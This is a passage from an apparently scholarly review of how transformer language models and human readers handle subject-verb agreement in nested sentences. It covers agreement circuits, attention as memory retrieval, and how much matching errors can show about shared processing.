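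The head spreads its attention broadly over the sentence, while a different head, in layer 17, concentrates on the subject noun. By the middle layers, "that" and the verb inside the clause have also received information from the subject. In a nested sentence, the information that "keys" is plural may therefore be available at several positions when the model predicts the inner verb. This study could not show whether that causes errors, because the relative clauses in its sentences have no subject of their own.

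### How the circuit forms in training

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, a 2026 study by Qing Yao and three co-authors, describes the most complete circuit so far. The study covers Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers of eight heads, and ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M. The final circuit in Pythia-1B has ten neurons at the subject, one attention head and eight neurons at the position where the verb is due. The head happens to have the same label as the one in Gemma 2B (layer 13, head 7), but the models are unrelated.

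The researchers tested the circuit in two ways. First, they replaced its activity with an average, which removes information about the particular subject. Second, they replaced its activity with that from the same sentence with the subject's number changed. The percentages below show how much of the model's preference the first replacement removed, and how much of the full effect of changing the subject's number the second reproduced. Both percentages are calculated from log odds.

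| What separates subject and verb | Average odds for the right verb | Removed by averaging (%) | Reproduced by copying (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 32 to 1 | 78 | 83 |
| Relative clause without its own subject | 88 to 1 | 86 | 89 |
| Relative clause with its own subject | 74 to 1 | 76 | 80 |
| Nothing | 659 to 1 | 67 | 78 |
| Various, in Wikipedia sentences | 73 to 1 | 73 | 82 |

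In sentences with a prepositional phrase, averaging reduced the odds from 32:1 to about 2:1. Copying reversed the preference to about 10:1 for the other verb. The circuit matters about as much in sentences like "The keys that the man holds are" (third row), although the researchers found it using only sentences with prepositional phrases. As in Gemma, nearly all of the head's effect passes through one direction.

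The models learned agreement within the first 2 per cent of training, but the circuit kept changing long afterwards. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 contributed most at first, but the head in layer 13 later became the main contributor. The number of important neurons at the subject generally fell. In Pythia-410M, no run ended with the same three leading heads it had when it first learned agreement. A model's accuracy can therefore stay almost constant while the way it produces the answer changes.

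Accuracy in Pythia-1B fell from 99.0 to 94.8 per cent, and all the remaining errors involved a noun of the opposite number between subject and verb. The circuit is also incomplete. The researchers selected some of its parts by hand, one of the earlier heads still carries some of the signal, and the circuit stops working well when an adverb follows the phrase.

### Other heads and other languages

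Two studies of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, locate agreement in different places. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) found that removing a small set of neurons from the attention part of layer 6 damaged agreement across one or two intervening nouns, while removing random sets of the same size did not. They found no such circuit in GPT-2 Medium.

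By contrast, *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) found the most influential heads in the last layer. In its prompts, the verb directly follows its subject, as in "Alice walks". The two results are therefore compatible with the patterns Finlayson and colleagues found, in which agreement depends on the middle layers when the verb is separated from its subject and on the top layers when the two are adjacent.

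Africa's circuit is less convincing in itself. Its 12 heads chose the right verb after a singular name 65 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the whole model and 50 per cent for guessing. For plural subjects such as "Alice and Bob", 23 heads reached only 53 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the whole model. Africa warns that the search, which added one head at a time, may have missed heads that matter only in combination. The search also left out neurons, which both Gemma and Pythia rely on for the last step.

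The results from Gemma suggest that a model may use the same parts for different languages. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, tested this with 29 languages and models from five families, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They gave the models prompts like "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: she" and measured which attention heads mattered. The models relied on similar heads for languages whose verbs change with the subject. The heads used for English were more similar to these in the third person singular, the only case in which a regular English verb takes an ending in the present tense.

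This makes it only slightly more reasonable to compare English-language models with Italian readers. The prompts contain no clauses, and Gidi and colleagues kept only the prompts that a model answered correctly. Two languages can share the heads that produce correct answers and still differ in their errors, as the opposite number biases of English and Italian models suggest.

### Two open dependencies

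No published study appears to have traced both dependencies through the same sentence. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers, found that only 19 per cent used interventions, and concluded that researchers still know little about the detailed mechanisms. Any explanation of the PSP errors must therefore be inferred from circuits that handle one dependency at a time.

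The explanation for the recurrent network does not apply to transformers. When the recurrent network reached "man", its long-range unit was already storing the number of "keys" and could not store another. A transformer keeps a separate vector for "man" even while "keys" is still waiting for its verb, and its attention heads run again at every position. The same head could therefore retrieve the singular number of "man" before "holds" and the plural number of "keys" before "are".

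A transformer may still have a bottleneck where it uses the information. If the main head passes number on through a single direction, whatever it takes from several nouns adds up to one value. A simplified version for "The keys that the man near the cabinets" is

$$N = w_{\text{keys}}\,n_{\text{keys}} + w_{\text{man}}\,n_{\text{man}} + w_{\text{cabinets}}\,n_{\text{cabinets}}$$

where *n* is 1 for a plural noun and 0 for a singular one, and *w* is the weight the head gives to that noun. The model predicts a plural verb if *N* is above some threshold. Suppose the weights are 0.15 for the outer subject, 0.60 for the inner subject and 0.25 for the attractor.

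| Condition | *N* | Correct inner verb | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSS | 0 | Singular | Right | Right |
| PSS | 0.15 | Singular | Right | Right |
| SSP | 0.25 | Singular | Right | Wrong |
| PSP | 0.40 | Singular | Wrong | Wrong |
| SPS | 0.60 | Plural | Right | Right |
| PPS | 0.75 | Plural | Right | Right |
| SPP | 0.85 | Plural | Right | Right |
| PPP | 1.00 | Plural | Right | Right |

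With a threshold of 0.3, the only failure is in PSP, the one condition in which GPT-2 fell below chance. With a threshold of 0.2, SSP fails as well. PSP and SSP are the two conditions in which Chinchilla was wrong more than half the time without a prompt. The weights are invented, but they show that a model can fail systematically on PSP sentences even when it gives the correct subject more weight than the other two nouns combined.

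RoBERTa failed on both PSP and SPS, which a low threshold cannot explain. It would fail on SPS only if the threshold were higher than the weight of the inner subject, and on PSP only if the threshold were lower than the combined weight of the other two nouns. To fail on both, it must give those two nouns together more weight than the correct subject. If RoBERTa combines number this way at all, it relied too much on the wrong nouns.

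### Possible causes of the PSP errors

The simplest explanation is that the head selects the wrong noun. In Chinchilla without a prompt, the attractor influenced errors more than the outer subject did, so the wrong noun is more likely to be "cabinets". But errors alone cannot establish this because, as the table above shows, a noun can contribute to errors without receiving the most weight.

Another possibility is that the model defaults to the plural, as Finlayson and colleagues suggest for GPT-2. This could mean that it predicts a plural verb whenever it lacks information about number. It could also mean that singular nouns leave hardly any signal, so even a weak plural signal from other nouns decides the verb's number.

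Pythia fits the idea of a weak singular signal better. The ten subject neurons in Pythia-1B respond strongly to plural nouns, but respond to singular nouns about as they do to non-nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov's results suggest that Pythia-70M also marks only the plural. The larger Pythia models always preferred singular verbs before they learned agreement, so their default was not plural.

Chinchilla's errors support the same conclusion, because most of them depended on a plural noun somewhere in the sentence. Without a prompt, it got the inner verb wrong in 92 per cent of PSP sentences, but in only 25 per cent of sentences with three singular nouns. Still, 25 per cent is high when no noun is plural, so a general preference for the plural form probably contributes as well.

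Weak clause marking could also be responsible. In Pythia-70M, many of the same features respond to relative clauses and to prepositional phrases. "The keys that the man near the cabinets" contains both, and the inner verb must agree with the noun before the phrase ("man") rather than the noun before the clause ("keys"). A model that detects only that an interruption has begun might use "keys" instead. This would explain interference from "keys" better than interference from "cabinets".

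### How to tell the causes apart

These explanations make different predictions about a model that gets the inner verb wrong. Researchers could stop the model just before that verb and either change the number signal that the head receives from each noun in turn, remove all number signals, or strengthen the features that mark the clause and the phrase.

| Cause of the error | Noun whose signal has the largest effect | Verb form with no number signal | Effect of stronger clause marking |
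|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong noun selected | "Keys" or "cabinets" | Either | None |
| Plural by default | "Man" | Plural | None |
| Weak singular signal | "Man" | Singular | None |
| Weak clause marking | "Keys" or "cabinets" | Either | More weight on "man", fewer errors |

Several causes may operate together, in which case the sizes of the effects would matter more than the predictions alone. The experiment would also have to account for indirect routes, because in Gemma information about the subject spreads to "that" and other words. Blocking the link to "keys" may therefore not stop information about its number from getting through. One of the small agreement models that Sharma and colleagues trained had a second route of this kind.

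A model that fails without a prompt but succeeds after two example sentences would be especially useful to study, because running the same test with and without the examples would show what they change. They might increase the weight on "man" or only raise the threshold for a plural verb. A higher threshold alone would add errors in SPS, where the correct inner verb is plural. Lampinen's examples reduced errors in both SPS and PSP, which suggests that they increase the weight on the inner subject.

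### Attention as memory retrieval

When a transformer gives the wrong noun too much weight, the error resembles the interference between similar nouns that cue-based retrieval predicts in people. In *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, Ryu and Lewis (2021) proposed that attention in GPT-2 works similarly to cue-based retrieval. The query corresponds to the retrieval cues, each key to the features of a word in memory, and the match between them to the word's activation.

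An attention head gives position *j* the weight

$$w_j = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{\,q \cdot k_m}}$$

where *q* is the query and *k* the key, leaving out a scaling factor. The weights add up to 1, so a second noun that matches equally well takes half the weight that the subject would otherwise have received. In Lewis and Vasishth's model, a cue that matches several nouns likewise gives each of them less activation. The main advantage of the transformer version is that the model learns its cues from text, whereas psychologists usually have to choose theirs by hand.

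Ryu and Lewis showed that a syntax-specialised head in GPT-2 has attention patterns consistent with this kind of interference. GPT-2's surprisal also reproduced a well-known human effect. People read "were" faster in "The key to the cabinets were rusty" than in "The key to the cabinet were rusty", although both sentences are ungrammatical. According to retrieval theory, readers sometimes retrieve "cabinets" by mistake and miss the error.

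The idea has some support from ordinary reading. In *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, Oh and Schuler (2022) measured how widely GPT-2's attention was spread at each word and how much it shifted from one word to the next. Both measures improved predictions of reading times beyond surprisal alone. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, published in May 2026, still uses Ryu and Lewis's approach.

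The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which would mean 144 retrievals at every word, far more than the one or two that Lewis and Vasishth's theory allows. In *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, Timkey and Linzen (2023) point out that different heads may also identify the subject in different ways. One might use number and another meaning, and it is unclear how to combine them into a single measure of difficulty.

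Their own model avoids this by having only one head. At a verb, it attended to the subject more often than chance, although nobody had trained it to. It also reproduced interference from number and from meaning. Interference from meaning makes readers find "The drawer with the knife cut the bread" more plausible than the same sentence with "handle" in place of "knife", because a knife can cut bread. These results support the comparison between attention and retrieval, but not the claim that GPT-2, which has many heads, retrieves words as people do.

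Retrieval theory also doesn't match the timing of GPT-2's predictions. In the theory, the verb supplies cues, so reading "were" starts a search for something plural. But GPT-2 assigns a probability to "were" before reading it. Attention measured at the verb therefore comes too late to affect the verb's surprisal, and the verb's number cannot have guided the earlier attention that did affect it. A plural noun such as "cabinets" can still affect the prediction, but not through a search started by the verb.

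Transformers differ most clearly from human readers on nested sentences. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, Titus von der Malsburg and Sebastian Padó tested eleven transformers with between 120 million and 4 billion parameters. In people, a misleading noun makes a wrong verb easier to read only when the subject is singular. With prepositional phrases, all eleven models reproduced this effect, and the misleading noun reduced the wrong verb's surprisal by 2.4 bits on average. Most models also showed an effect with plural subjects, where readers show none.

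When the misleading noun was the outer subject and the verb belonged to the relative clause, the models' results differed, and none matched the human pattern. One possible reason, suggested by the results from GPT-2 Medium, is that a plural outer subject strongly affected the model's inner verb whether the inner subject was singular or plural, while in reading experiments it affects only verbs with singular subjects.

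## What matching human errors shows about shared processing

Transformers share some errors with human readers but not others. GPT-4 accepted level-2 sentences with a missing verb more often than complete ones, as many English readers do, but the eleven models that von der Malsburg and Padó tested did not reproduce the human pattern inside relative clauses. Shared errors can provide anything from almost no evidence to considerable evidence that people and a model process sentences in the same way, depending on what else could have caused the errors, but they do not prove it.

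### Two clocks with the same face

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, formalize an argument that researchers often make when comparing networks with brains. The first premise is that if a model's behaviour correlates with human behaviour, the model does what people do. The second is that a particular model's behaviour does correlate with human behaviour. It follows that this model does what people do, but Guest and Martin doubt that anyone explicitly believes the first premise. The defensible premise is the converse, that if a model does what people do, its behaviour will correlate with theirs. Using that premise and an observed correlation to conclude that the model does what people do is a fallacy called affirming the consequent.

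Very different mechanisms can do the same job, which philosophers call multiple realizability. For example, two mantelpiece clocks can look identical and show the same time, though one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. You would learn nothing about the inside of one by taking the other apart.

Guest and Martin also notice a double standard. If matches show that a network is like a brain, mismatches should show the opposite. Yet when an imperceptible change to a photograph makes an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon, researchers usually conclude that the network needs different training or a better design. Guest and Martin don't object to using networks as models of the mind, but they want researchers to propose a mechanism first and then collect evidence for or against it.

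### Levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information. For nested sentences they look like this:

| Level | Question | Possible answers for nested sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve? | Linking each verb to its subject |
| Algorithmic | Which representations and steps does it use? | A stack, repeated searches through a queue, matching by depth, retrieval by cues |
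| Implementation | What carries out the steps? | Neurons, computer chips |

Correct answers are evidence only about the first level, the problem being solved, because every procedure at the second level can produce them. Errors are more informative because different procedures fail in different places. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, use the same levels to divide the work between grammar and networks. In their view, symbolic rules describe the problem that people and networks both solve, while networks increasingly explain how minds approximate those rules. We would therefore expect people and networks to share a problem, and the disagreement is about the procedures they use to solve it.

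Matching errors give only limited evidence that language models and people process sentences in the same way. In their 2020 review, Lakretz and colleagues list several explanations for why people fail at level 2. The words may be too far apart, similar nouns may compete in memory, or the construction may be too rare to expect. In a theory by Paul Smolensky, the number of dimensions needed to store a sentence's structure grows exponentially with its complexity, so the brain doesn't have enough neurons for very complex sentences. Lakretz and colleagues themselves propose that only a few units carry grammatical number over long distances. A language model's failure at level 2 is compatible with all five explanations.

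### How much a match should count

Bayes' rule shows how far a match should change someone's mind:

$$\frac{P(\text{same} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{different} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{same})}{P(\text{different})} \times \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{same})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{different})}$$

Here "same" means the model and people use the same procedure. Suppose someone starts out 20 per cent confident of that (odds of 1 to 4). All the numbers in this example are invented.

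| Error pattern | Chance of a match if the procedure is the same | Chance of a match if it is different | Confidence after a match | Confidence after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival mechanisms also predict it | 90% | 75% | 23% | 9% |
| Only the shared procedure predicts it | 90% | 9% | 71% | 3% |

In the first row, a match multiplies the odds of shared processing by 1.2, so confidence barely changes. In the second row, it multiplies them by 10. The model matches people equally well in both rows, but a model using a different procedure would match them much more often in the first.

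Most of the matches on nested sentences belong near the first row. Almost any limited system does worse as nesting gets deeper. GPT-4 could prefer a missing verb because three verbs in a row are rare, without having forgotten anything. Lakretz and his co-workers used their network to derive two predictions for Italian readers. The one that retrieval theories also make came true, and the more distinctive one did not.

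Two things raise the values in the middle column. People and models learn from the same language, so both pick up its common patterns whatever procedures they use. Networks are also flexible. Guest and Martin quote Massaro's 1988 warning that a single network can simulate results that imply mutually exclusive psychological processes. Ten matches that all follow from the same word frequencies are little more evidence than one match, so it would be wrong to multiply the odds ten times.

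People and a model can get many of the same sentences right or wrong by chance. Suppose each gets 70 per cent of a set of sentences right, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right on 49 per cent of the sentences and both wrong on 9 per cent, so they will agree on 58 per cent. If they agree on 70 per cent instead, that is only 12 points above chance, out of a possible 42. Studies that compare averages for whole constructions, as most of those on nesting do, cannot show whether people and models agree on individual sentences more often than chance predicts.

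### When a mismatch means little

Different errors do not necessarily show that two systems use different procedures, either. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance to machines. A system may know more than its behaviour reveals because something incidental limits that behaviour. Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but they stare for longer when psychologists show them an object floating without support. They know something about gravity but lack the motor control to show it. A small child would also score low on tests of how "brain-like" a machine's behaviour is, despite having a human brain.

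Firestone takes three remedies from research on vision. Each has a counterpart for nested sentences:

| Remedy | Example from vision | Counterpart for nesting |
|---|---|---|
| Give the machine human limits | Alterations designed to fool networks that see through a model of the retina also fool people at a glance | Making GPT-2's input forgetful, as Hahn and colleagues did |
| Give people the machine's limits | People who must choose from a network's own labels often agree with its odd choices | Having people choose "holds" or "hold" with no instructions or practice |
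| Fit the task to each | Networks seemed to lack a sharp human drop in recognising ever smaller image patches, until researchers used patches chosen for networks | Giving models example sentences where people get training |

Nobody seems to have tried the second remedy on nested sentences. Lampinen compares testing a general-purpose model without context to shouting a question at a stranger in the street. He contrasts such models, which learn from all kinds of text, with the small networks that psychologists train on a single task. Those networks need no prompt because they can only do that task.

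In the invented example, an unfair test lowers the chance of a match even when the procedure is the same. If that chance drops from 90 to 30 per cent in the second row, a mismatch reduces confidence in a shared procedure from 20 to 16 per cent, rather than to 3 per cent. So an unprompted model's failure on PSP sentences is weak evidence about its procedure.

Comparisons can also be unfair when they score machines against an inflated picture of what people can do, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes as anthropofabulation. In a clear example from research on nesting, Dentella and colleagues used centre-embedded sentences to test whether models know English grammar, but their human participants judged 47 per cent of them correctly.

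Some differences between models and people remain after every correction. Firestone gives the example of nine image networks that stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Human limits cannot explain this difference, because people did better and had the same two answers to choose from. Chinchilla's errors may be a similar case. After eight examples, it made more errors on the outer verb, whereas the Italian students made more on the inner one. Prompting removed the gap in accuracy but not this difference. However, the model and the students were tested in different languages and on different tasks, so further corrections might still remove it.

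### Do models have a competence of their own?

Firestone's argument assumes that a model has underlying knowledge which its performance can hide. In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026) doubt this assumption because of the way people struggle with centre-embedding. "John ate apple the" is just bad English, but a level-2 sentence is hard in a way that varies. The difficulty grows with each level of embedding, shows up in reaction times, and eases if the innermost subject is a pronoun. A grammatical rule against deep nesting would explain none of this, but limited working memory acting on an unlimited grammar does. Ziv and colleagues see no reason to think that more time or working memory would change what a language model does with such sentences.

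Their other objection is that people separate what is correct from what is likely. A level-2 sentence is correct but unlikely, while "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is incorrect but a common kind of slip. A language model provides only likelihoods. They argue that asking it whether a sentence is correct doesn't help, because its answer might not reflect an internal notion of correctness. They allow that research on the inner workings of models might one day find such a notion.

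The results with written reasoning count against the claim about time and memory. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reason before answering, its score on who-did-what questions about implausible level-6 sentences rose from 43 to 92 per cent. This improvement looks much like that of Miller and Chomsky's person, who does better with pencil and paper without learning anything new.

The parallel is imperfect because a person who runs out of memory has lost some of the words, whereas Claude still has access to the whole sentence. Written reasoning gives a model more steps and somewhere to put intermediate results, but it may also change the procedure the model uses. Claude might guess from nearby words and plausible meanings when it answers directly, but work outwards clause by clause when it reasons. In that case, the scores with and without reasoning would not reflect the same knowledge under different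 limits. Researchers could test this by disabling the components that the model uses to link subjects to verbs when it answers directly. If the model then also failed with reasoning, both ways of answering would depend on the same knowledge.

The gains from example sentences address a different part of the objection. Two short examples removed most of Chinchilla's errors on PSP sentences, so something other than missing knowledge must have caused those errors. The examples add no working memory, so this gap between competence and performance is more like a person misunderstanding the task than running out of memory. Ziv and colleagues have a stronger case if they mean only that models lack the human kind of gap.

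It is also unclear whether the human signs they list require such a gap. Without examples, GPT-4 too became gradually less accurate as nesting deepened, and Lakretz and colleagues' recurrent network made fewer errors when one of the subjects was a pronoun. Yet neither system has a separate memory store that fills up. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the defence offered for people's trouble with deep nesting may also apply to some network failures.

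Hardt goes further in the other direction and interprets GPT-4's high scores as close to pure competence, meaning knowledge of the grammar without the limits that obscure it in people. Inferring knowledge from accuracy has the same weakness as inferring procedure from errors. A system with knowledge of the grammar would score highly, but so would one that had learned from the examples which noun position holds the answer, and Hardt's materials do not rule out the second explanation. GPT-4 also never scored above 84 per cent on the next clause out at level 4, so something limits its performance even if its competence is pure.

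### Equal scores by different means

Lappin takes a position between these two. He accepts that models equal or outperform people on many linguistic tasks, but argues that they do so by different means. Some of his best evidence comes from ratings of how natural a sentence sounds. When people read a sentence after other text, their ratings move towards the middle of the scale, with bad sentences rated higher and good ones lower. This compression disappears when they see a picture first. Vision-language models' ratings correlate closely with human ones, but they show the compression with pictures too.

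Lappin suggests that people filter out an image when they judge a sentence, while everything in a model's context affects its result. He says people's ratings are compressed with text for a different reason, because reading takes up attention and a coherent context makes odd sentences easier to accept. If he is right, the same pattern of ratings has different causes in people and in models.

He infers from behaviour that processing differs, so Firestone's caution applies to his conclusion too. For nesting, his evidence is mainly that models outperform people, which he attributes to better access to earlier words. But a person with a perfect memory might do the same while following ordinary human procedures, so memory size alone is a weak reason to say that the procedures differ.

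Other researchers value networks without claiming that any one of them is a copy of the mind. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, describe networks as a language for stating hypotheses about computation. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, likewise treat modelling with networks as a research programme. Its worth then depends on whether it keeps producing hypotheses that survive testing, and one failed model does not refute it.

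Ziv and colleagues consider a narrower use of models, as stand-ins for some future theory of language learning that assumes little inborn grammar. If a network with no such grammar learns a construction from as much text as a child hears, a better theory of that kind might manage it too. They compared models trained on between 8.6 million words and word fragments, about ten months of what a child hears, and 9 trillion, more than 800,000 years' worth. So far they find no support for this use in the constructions they examined. The training sizes also matter when the largest models match people, because the match may reflect more exposure to language than any person could have.

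### Phrases in people and in ChatGPT

Some experiments test for structure without relying on errors. In *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation in both Humans and Large Language Models*, Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024) asked whether people and ChatGPT group words into constituents, the phrases from which linguists build the tree of a sentence. The task was to imitate John, who has a special way of speaking. He says "she had" for "She had an idea", and the task was to give his version of "We put some orders together". The instructions didn't mention phrases or deletion. The answer "We put together" deletes a whole phrase, "some orders", while "We put some" splits that phrase.

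Thirty native English speakers and thirty native Chinese speakers did 24 such items, and ChatGPT did thousands. The humans and ChatGPT both deleted whole phrases far more often than chance would predict. The researchers could use the deleted words to reconstruct a tree for each sentence that resembled the one linguists would draw. The published version appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2025 and covers 372 participants, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025).

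A more telling result is that people and ChatGPT had similar preferences about which phrase to remove. Suppose John has removed a noun phrase that directly follows a verb, and the new sentence has "for the future" after its verb. One could remove "the future", which is the same kind of phrase, or "for the future", which is in the same place in the syntax tree. Both people and ChatGPT favoured the phrase in the same place in English, but leaned towards the same kind of phrase in Chinese. Native Chinese speakers switched to the English preference when they did the task in English, and the difference between languages remained when the sentences had the same structure and word order in both.

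In a control described in the supplement to *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation in humans and large language models*, researchers trained a small GPT-2 on the task with no prior exposure to text, giving it only the properties and positions of individual words. It needed hundreds of examples or more to delete phrases as often as people did after one. It also favoured the same kind of phrase in both languages, whereas people and ChatGPT reversed their preference between the two. This shared reversal belongs in the second row of the invented table, at least as evidence against the word-based alternative.

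Other explanations remain possible. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer pointed out that participants might recognise the task as a grammar exercise and apply what they had learned at school. Another wondered whether ChatGPT had been trained on sentences with their phrases labelled. In Language Log's *Latent trees*, Mark Liberman argues that word statistics already contain much of this structure. In a billion words of medical text, "sickle cell" occurs 10,561 times and "cell anemia" 2,422 times, which is enough to group the phrase correctly as "[sickle cell] anemia". On that view, people and models could arrive at the same phrases because both can find them in the statistics of the language.

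The supplement contains a hint of this. Among the 30 matched sentences, those that drew more "same kind" answers from people also tended to draw more from ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.81 in Chinese and 0.45 in English). But the preference also rose when the verb and preposition were a familiar pair, such as "look at", so people and ChatGPT may both simply avoid splitting such pairs. The match is also uneven, since on these sentences in Chinese people deleted a whole phrase 97 per cent of the time and ChatGPT only 43 per cent.

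The study supports the view that readers and models meet one precondition for handling nesting, which is treating an embedded clause as a unit. A reader or model has to treat "that the man holds" this way to link "keys" to "are" by structure. The sentences came mostly from newspapers and magazines and were not specially selected for centre-embedding, so the experiment cannot show how readers or models handle two open dependencies.

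### Recordings from the brain

Brain recordings provide evidence about people that error rates cannot. *Differential networks for processing structural dependencies in human language* (2023) compared nested with crossed sentences of four and six words. Nested sentences produced more activity in frontal regions on both sides of the brain, including the inferior frontal gyri, and in temporal and parietal regions in known syntax networks. Crossed sentences produced more activity only in a small area towards the back of the left hemisphere.

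In the experiment by Ferrigno and colleagues, adults seemed to use a queue for both nested and crossed sequences. If people also used one procedure for both orders in sentences, such a clear division between brain regions would be surprising, so they may use a queue only for artificial sequences. But the location of brain activity doesn't show which procedure people use. A region could be more active because it runs a stack or because it searches a queue several times.

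*Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (2025) compares brains with models directly. The researchers used the activity of each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers to predict electrical signals recorded from people's brains as they processed natural language. In Broca's area, a frontal region important for language, the deeper the layer, the later the activity it best predicted. The result was similar for Llama 2.

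A match in timing narrows down the possible procedures more than a single correlation would, but many systems that refine their interpretation step by step would show the same match. Guest and Martin's paper is largely about correlations of this type. The recordings also used ordinary language, which hardly ever contains deep nesting. *Linguistics and human brain*, a 2026 review, still treats the question of whether language models compute hierarchical structure as brains do or only reproduce the behaviour as open. No published study appears to have recorded people's brain activity on nested sentences and compared it with a transformer's internal activity on the same sentences.

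### Tests that would separate the explanations

Comparing languages is one way to find patterns that only some mechanisms predict. The missing-verb illusion differs between Dutch and English in the direction that experience predicts, but the size of the difference would be a stricter test. When the middle verb was missing, the surprisal of Frank and colleagues' network rose by 0.91 in Dutch and fell by 0.31 in English. If surprisal determines reading time in the same way in both languages, the slowdown in Dutch should be about three times the speed-up in English. Their experiment had only 24 Dutch readers, too few to measure such a ratio. Researchers could also train models on different mixtures of Dutch and English and check whether the illusion in bilingual readers varies with their own mixture of the two languages.

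*Same Sentences, Different Grammars, Different Brain Responses?* (2026) uses a similar design to compare brain responses to case and agreement in Hindi and Nepali, two related languages with different rules. When the sentences are closely matched, a difference between Hindi and Nepali readers is more likely to come from the grammar than from the words.

Interference between nouns gives a second set of predictions, and existing data show the pattern of errors to look for. The next table gives the percentage of errors on a singular inner verb in Long-Nested sentences. The students' figures come from Lampinen's reanalysis and cover only their first encounter with each kind of sentence.

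| Plural nouns in the sentence | Italian students | Chinchilla, no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 25 |
| Attractor | 33 | 72 |
| Outer subject | 62 | 41 |
| Both | 54 | 92 |
| Both, if the two separate effects added up | 80 | 88 |

Together, the two plural nouns make Chinchilla almost certain to err, while the students seem to level off around the error rate expected from guessing. That would make sense if readers lose track of whether "man" is singular or plural and then guess, whereas the model follows the wrong information. However, each of the 55 students gave only one answer, so the gap between 54 and 80 is only slightly larger than chance could explain, and the English bias towards plurals inflates Chinchilla's errors.

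A proper test would give people and the model the same English sentences, ask people to choose the verb form before seeing it, and vary the number of plural nouns. If human errors also rose well past 50 per cent, and on the same sentences as the model's, that would rule out most explanations based on simple forgetting. The opposite result would also be informative, provided the model had received examples and people had no more help than the model.

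The remaining approach is to alter one component of the model, such as the features that mark the start of a clause, and see which sentences the model then gets wrong. Researchers would use the component's role to predict errors on constructions that nobody has tested on people. They would publish those predictions, along with what retrieval and integration cost predict for the same sentences, before running the experiment. Lakretz and his colleagues followed roughly this order with a recurrent network, but nobody has done so with a transformer.

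Brain responses could make such predictions more specific. A verb that disagrees with its subject in number usually causes an early response after about 300 milliseconds and another after about 600. The first may reflect a violated prediction and the second an attempt to revise the interpretation. A language model's probabilities before the verb correspond at most to the prediction. So if altering a component weakens the model's preference for the right verb in certain sentences, and people share that mechanism, their early response to a wrong verb should be weaker in those sentences. The late response need not weaken, because readers can still search their memory after seeing the verb.
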